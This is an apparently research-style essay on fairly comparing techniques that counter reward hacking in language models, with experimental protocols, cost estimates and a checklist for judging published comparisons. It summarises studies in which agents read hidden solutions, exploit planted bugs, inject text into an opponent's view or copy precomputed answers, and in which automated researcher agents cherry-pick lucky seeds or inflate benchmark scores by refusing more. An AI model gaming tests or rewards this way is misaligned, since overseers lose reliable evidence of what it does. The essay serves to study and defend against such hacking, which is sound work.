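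Their own example uses a small grid world with four rooms to test whether methods that encourage exploration improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it often visits. Agents that began episodes in rarely visited states improved over more of the grid. The result suggests that the method is useful when important states are hard to reach, which a ranking by average score wouldn't have shown.

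Reveron-Fonseca's experiment is a stronger example, because a careful benchmark result had pointed to the wrong explanation. Over 30 seeds, the agent with memory beat the one without by 25 points, and chance could not explain the gap. Most of the advantage came from knowing the time, though the result looked like evidence for the value of memory. Each episode ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so an agent that could count steps had an advantage. A memory-free agent of the same size that received the time as an extra input succeeded on 91.7% of the sealed levels, compared with 95.0% for the agent with memory. Without that input, a network of nearly the same size reached 65.1%. The gap might therefore be much smaller in an environment without a deadline, though Reveron-Fonseca didn't test this.

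Experiments like these still need enough seeds to detect the predicted effect, and they can't establish how common the relevant conditions are in practice. But they can test narrower claims without ranking every remedy in every environment. For example, the break-even rule for monitors gives a solve rate below which penalising suspected hacks should stop working. A laboratory could test this using training sets with solve rates just above and just below that threshold.

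## A protocol for comparing techniques and a way to judge published comparisons

A laboratory that needs a ranking can avoid many of these problems by making its choices in a fixed order, starting with the claim it wants to support. The steps below are for comparing training techniques meant to counter reward hacking. Most also apply to auditing tools, with target models in place of starting models.

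### State the claim and fix the choices

A claim has to specify the techniques, the outcome and the population of settings. "Penalties beat inoculation prompting" is too vague to test. A better version is that when models of 3 to 8 billion parameters train on problems whose tests they can overwrite, penalties leave less hacking than inoculation prompting and reduce coding accuracy by at most two points. Readers can then tell which settings belong in the experiment and which results would count against the claim. The settings should also resemble the eventual use, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* recommends for methods that alter a model's internal activity.

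Researchers should then publish the settings, the main measure, the number of seeds, the length of training and the rules for excluding runs, all before they start. Otherwise the choices can drift in favour of their own technique.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, shows how much a small scoring rule can matter. The plan was to exclude empty replies, but the analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score of 4. Under the original plan, which also averaged the scores differently, the result for GPT-5.2 isn't significant (p = 0.08). Readers know this because *IatroBench* published a table comparing the planned tests with those it ran.

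Researchers can still run a pilot before fixing their choices. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a pilot on 14 existing models. The researchers then registered their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and a rule for which future models would qualify, and tested the six qualifying models that came out later. They couldn't have adjusted the registered analysis to suit those models, because none of them existed yet.

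Training length also belongs on the list. In Wong's first comparison, with three seeds and 200 training steps, probe penalties stopped hacking in every run. In the November 2026 version, with ten seeds and 400 steps, Wong and colleagues found that most runs with a probe penalty still hacked. The probe also changed between versions, so the longer training may not explain the different results.

### Run the controls

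Three controls make a remedy's results interpretable. A model trained with the loophole but without the remedy shows how much hacking there was to prevent. A model trained without the loophole shows how much training could have achieved without hacking. The original model, before any training, shows whether training helped at all.

Every technique should also use the same starting model, training data and starting states. If a technique changes one of these, for example by removing hard examples, an untreated run needs the same change, and so do the other techniques where possible. The test problems should stay the same throughout, as they did when Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training data.

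Training techniques can also be compared against repairing the environment. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested AI agents on office-style computing jobs with shortcuts available, such as a file of precomputed answers. Simple repairs, such as removing access to that file, cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points (an 88% relative reduction) without reducing task success. A training remedy that does worse than these repairs is useful mainly for loopholes nobody has found yet.

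### Use environments that record the hack

Researchers often ask a language model to judge whether a response is a hack. This is risky when a remedy for hacking also uses a similar judge, because hacks that the judges can't recognise are neither penalised nor counted.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids the problem by planting the hacks. Its developers put 21 text games inside an imitation file system, and a program flags four actions:

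- reading a hidden solution
- exploiting a planted bug, such as a version of Wordle that accepts short words and fills in the missing letters correctly
- reading an opponent's instructions
- inserting text into what the opponent sees.

Thaman's benchmark uses more realistic tasks. It logs every command and file access, and a separate program recomputes the right answer. It scores correctness and hacking separately, since an agent can get the right answer by copying it. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand and found three wrong flags and no missed hacks.

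These checks catch only the kinds of hack that somebody anticipated, so researchers should still read a sample of the unflagged runs. A flag also doesn't prove intent, because an agent may open a file while exploring.

The unit of counting also matters. When an agent played ten Wordle games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, it almost always hacked again after hacking once, so the ten games are closer to one observation than to ten. The developers count a whole series as hacked or not hacked, because hacking often begins only after the agent has played several games.

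### Vary the settings within a budget

The experiment should vary the environment, the difficulty and the starting model, because each of them can change the result. Thaman found that models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used more on harder versions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on some exploits and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models hacked more on the new exploits, but Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

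Suppose a laboratory has four techniques, three starting models, three levels of difficulty and four environments, and wants five seeds for each combination. There are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 settings, so the full experiment needs 36 × 4 × 5 = 720 training runs. A smaller design needs only 12 × 4 × 5 = 240 runs. It uses 12 of the 36 settings, chosen so that each environment appears once with each model and once with each level of difficulty.

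| Environment | Small model | Mid-size model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| 2 | Medium | Hard | Easy |
| 3 | Hard | Easy | Medium |
| 4 | Easy | Hard | Medium |

From these runs, the laboratory can estimate how the gap between two techniques changes on average with the environment, the model and the difficulty. The estimates assume that the three influences simply add up. If they don't, the design can't show which combination is responsible. For instance, the large model meets hard tasks only in environment 1. If technique A unexpectedly loses there, the cause could be any of these:

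- the large model in environment 1, whatever the difficulty
- hard tasks in environment 1, whatever the model
- the large model on hard tasks, whatever the environment
- something specific to that one setting.

Statisticians call effects confounded when an experiment can't separate them. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the example of a chemical product tested in eight of the 16 combinations of four factors. This experiment can't distinguish the interaction of acid and catalyst concentration from the interaction of temperature and monomer concentration.

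The laboratory can use some of the runs it saved to investigate. It could try the large model on hard tasks in another environment and on medium tasks in environment 1, and the mid-size model on hard tasks in environment 1. With two techniques and five seeds each, these three settings take 30 runs. Defining "hard" by each model's own solve rate also helps separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the model.

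Varying the starting states adds little compute if researchers do it only in the final test, since they can test each trained model from many starts. Controls take more compute, because an untreated run and a no-loophole run for every setting and seed would add 120 runs, for a total of 360.

Wong's first comparison cost $7,909 in computing, according to a funding request on Manifund, a charitable funding website. Of this, $7,025 went on rented processors and $884 on a language-model judge. Runs that also recorded the model's internal activity cost about $60 each. At that price, 240 runs would cost $14,400, 360 runs $21,600 and 720 runs $43,200. Runs of 400 steps would presumably cost about twice as much.

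Four environments are also very few for a claim about new ones. With two seeds instead of five, the same 240 runs would cover ten environments.

### Hold out whole families of environments

A technique may do well in the environments where researchers developed it only because it suits those environments. The final test therefore needs environments that played no part in development. This matters more as the number of attempts grows, and AI agents can now make hundreds.

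Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

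For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods selected from the leaders also beat it in almost all of the audits with Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third.

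They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and each team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks they hadn't seen, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Some methods scored well simply by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

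A high leaderboard rank was also a poor predictor of audit results. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Untrained model | Method near the middle of the leaderboard | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these problems, so they can't say whether progress really stops in the middle of the leaderboard.

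Part of a winner's lead is luck, as when researchers report the best of several tuning settings. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best would look about 5.3 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, so they treat as the final test Petri, which played no part in that choice.

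New levels of a familiar task may not differ enough from the old ones to expose a method that relies on a shortcut. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked similar agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. Methods that relied on patterns like this also passed tests on different problems from the same field, because the patterns held there too.

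Wen and colleagues then took two methods from a dataset of chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production system, where the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

The held-out family should therefore differ in both the task and the loophole. If a remedy was developed on coding problems with overwritable tests, researchers could test it on sycophancy in medical chat. They should also use the held-out set only once. Wen and colleagues let their agents request scores without limit, and some agents tried many seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. A limit on requests prevented this only when it was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

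### Tune equally and report every setting

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and no chance to revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods per problem.

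A later experiment was closer to equal tuning. The agents started from a human proposal in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30, and both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that much of the agents' lead came from repeated attempts, although they were free to abandon the human ideas.

Checks on task performance also need enough data. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Every winning method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

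The report should give the result for every technique, setting and seed, and list the pairs of techniques whose order changes. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), a study of systems that generate 3D objects from text, usefully sorts pairs of systems into those with the same leader in every configuration, those in which the leader changes, and those that tie in at least one configuration but never reverse order. It calls a system a "stable winner" only if it beats every rival in every configuration. These labels ignore noise, so an alignment comparison would also have to test whether noise could explain each change of leader.

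If the ranking reverses, the most useful result is the condition that separates the two cases. "A wins when the model solves more than 35% of the problems, and B wins below that" is more helpful than naming a single overall winner.

### Rank by the average or by the worst setting

Suppose two remedies leave the following percentages of episodes hacked with four loopholes.

| | Loopholes 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Loophole 4 | Average | Worst |
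|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| Technique B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A does better than B on average but worse in the worst case. If a share w of real use resembles loophole 4, A leaves (5 + 40w)% of episodes hacked, which is less than B's 20% as long as w is below 37.5%. A developer who doesn't know w exactly may still be confident that it is well below that.

Hacks can also do different amounts of damage. If w is 10%, A causes less total damage unless a hack through loophole 4 is more than 5.4 times as harmful as the others. When a failure would be severe or irreversible and nobody can put an upper bound on w, B is the safer choice. It might be best to repair loophole 4 and use A.

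Two models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also rank differently by average and by worst case. Across the four types of hack, gpt-oss-120B had an average hack rate of 13.8%, compared with 20.2% for gemini-3.1-pro. But its highest rate on any one type was 44%, compared with 34.3% for gemini-3.1-pro. The 44% is only 11 of 25 series of games, so the difference between the worst cases could easily be chance.

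Noise tends to make the worst of several results look worse than it is. If a technique has the same true hack rate in 12 settings and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the highest estimate will be about 8 points too high on average. Researchers should therefore repeat the setting that looked worst with new seeds, and test every technique in the same settings.

Ranking by the worst setting also works badly when every technique fails in one setting. If a fifth loophole left 90% of episodes hacked with A and 92% with B, A would win on the worst setting by two points, although B would still be far better on loophole 4. One solution is to rank techniques by their largest regret, where regret is how far a technique falls short of the best one in a setting. B then ranks first, because its largest regret is 15 points, on each of the first three loopholes, while A's is 25, on loophole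 4.

Chen and colleagues used a compromise between the average and the worst case. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

They then took the geometric mean of the shares. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so it ranks below a method with 0.5 on all three. If any share is zero or negative, the score is zero.

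When a laboratory doesn't know the deployment conditions, it could set a maximum acceptable hack rate for every setting and choose the technique with the best average among those that never exceed it. It would have to set the limit before seeing the results, and it might find that no technique qualifies.

### Cost, comparability and overfitting

Many laboratories can't afford even 240 long training runs, but the cost depends heavily on the kind of training. A $60 run in Wong's first comparison used five processors for about 3.5 hours, while a method in Chen and colleagues' study used one for half an hour. Researchers can also begin with small tasks. Thaman's benchmark includes a cheap set that shows the same rise in exploits as chains of tasks get longer. At a chain length of five, however, the exploit rate is 2.3%, compared with 8.1% on the main tasks, so it takes many more episodes to tell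 two remedies apart. A laboratory that can afford only one setting can still publish a sound result if it limits its claim to that setting.

Results are hard to compare when every laboratory chooses its own settings. If each study included one public environment in its standard form, with the standard starting model and training length, their results on that environment could be compared directly. Each study could then choose the rest of its settings to suit the claim it is testing.

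Later techniques can also overfit to published settings, and later models may train on them. Researchers can publish the environments they used for development, keep a few families private for the final test, and replace those once they are released. Outsiders can't check a result on private environments until the release, so an independent group should hold them if possible. No held-out set covers everything. Anthropic notes in its summary of the automated research that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

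### Ten questions about a published comparison

1. Which settings does the claim cover, and how many of them did the researchers test?
2. Did they fix the settings, the main measure and the training length in advance, and do they list any changes?
3. How often did the untreated model misbehave? If the rate was close to zero, the techniques had nothing to prevent.
4. How well did the models do the task with the loophole closed, and was the test large enough to detect a loss that matters?
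5. Did every technique start from the same model, data and starting states?
6. Did every technique get the same amount of tuning?
7. How many methods or versions did the researchers try before they reported the winner?
8. Did the final test use a different family of environments, and had anyone seen its results before choosing the winner?
9. Does the same technique win with each model, difficulty and environment? If not, are the gaps in both directions larger than the variation between seeds?
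10. Would a different technique win in the worst setting, or with weights that match the reader's own use?
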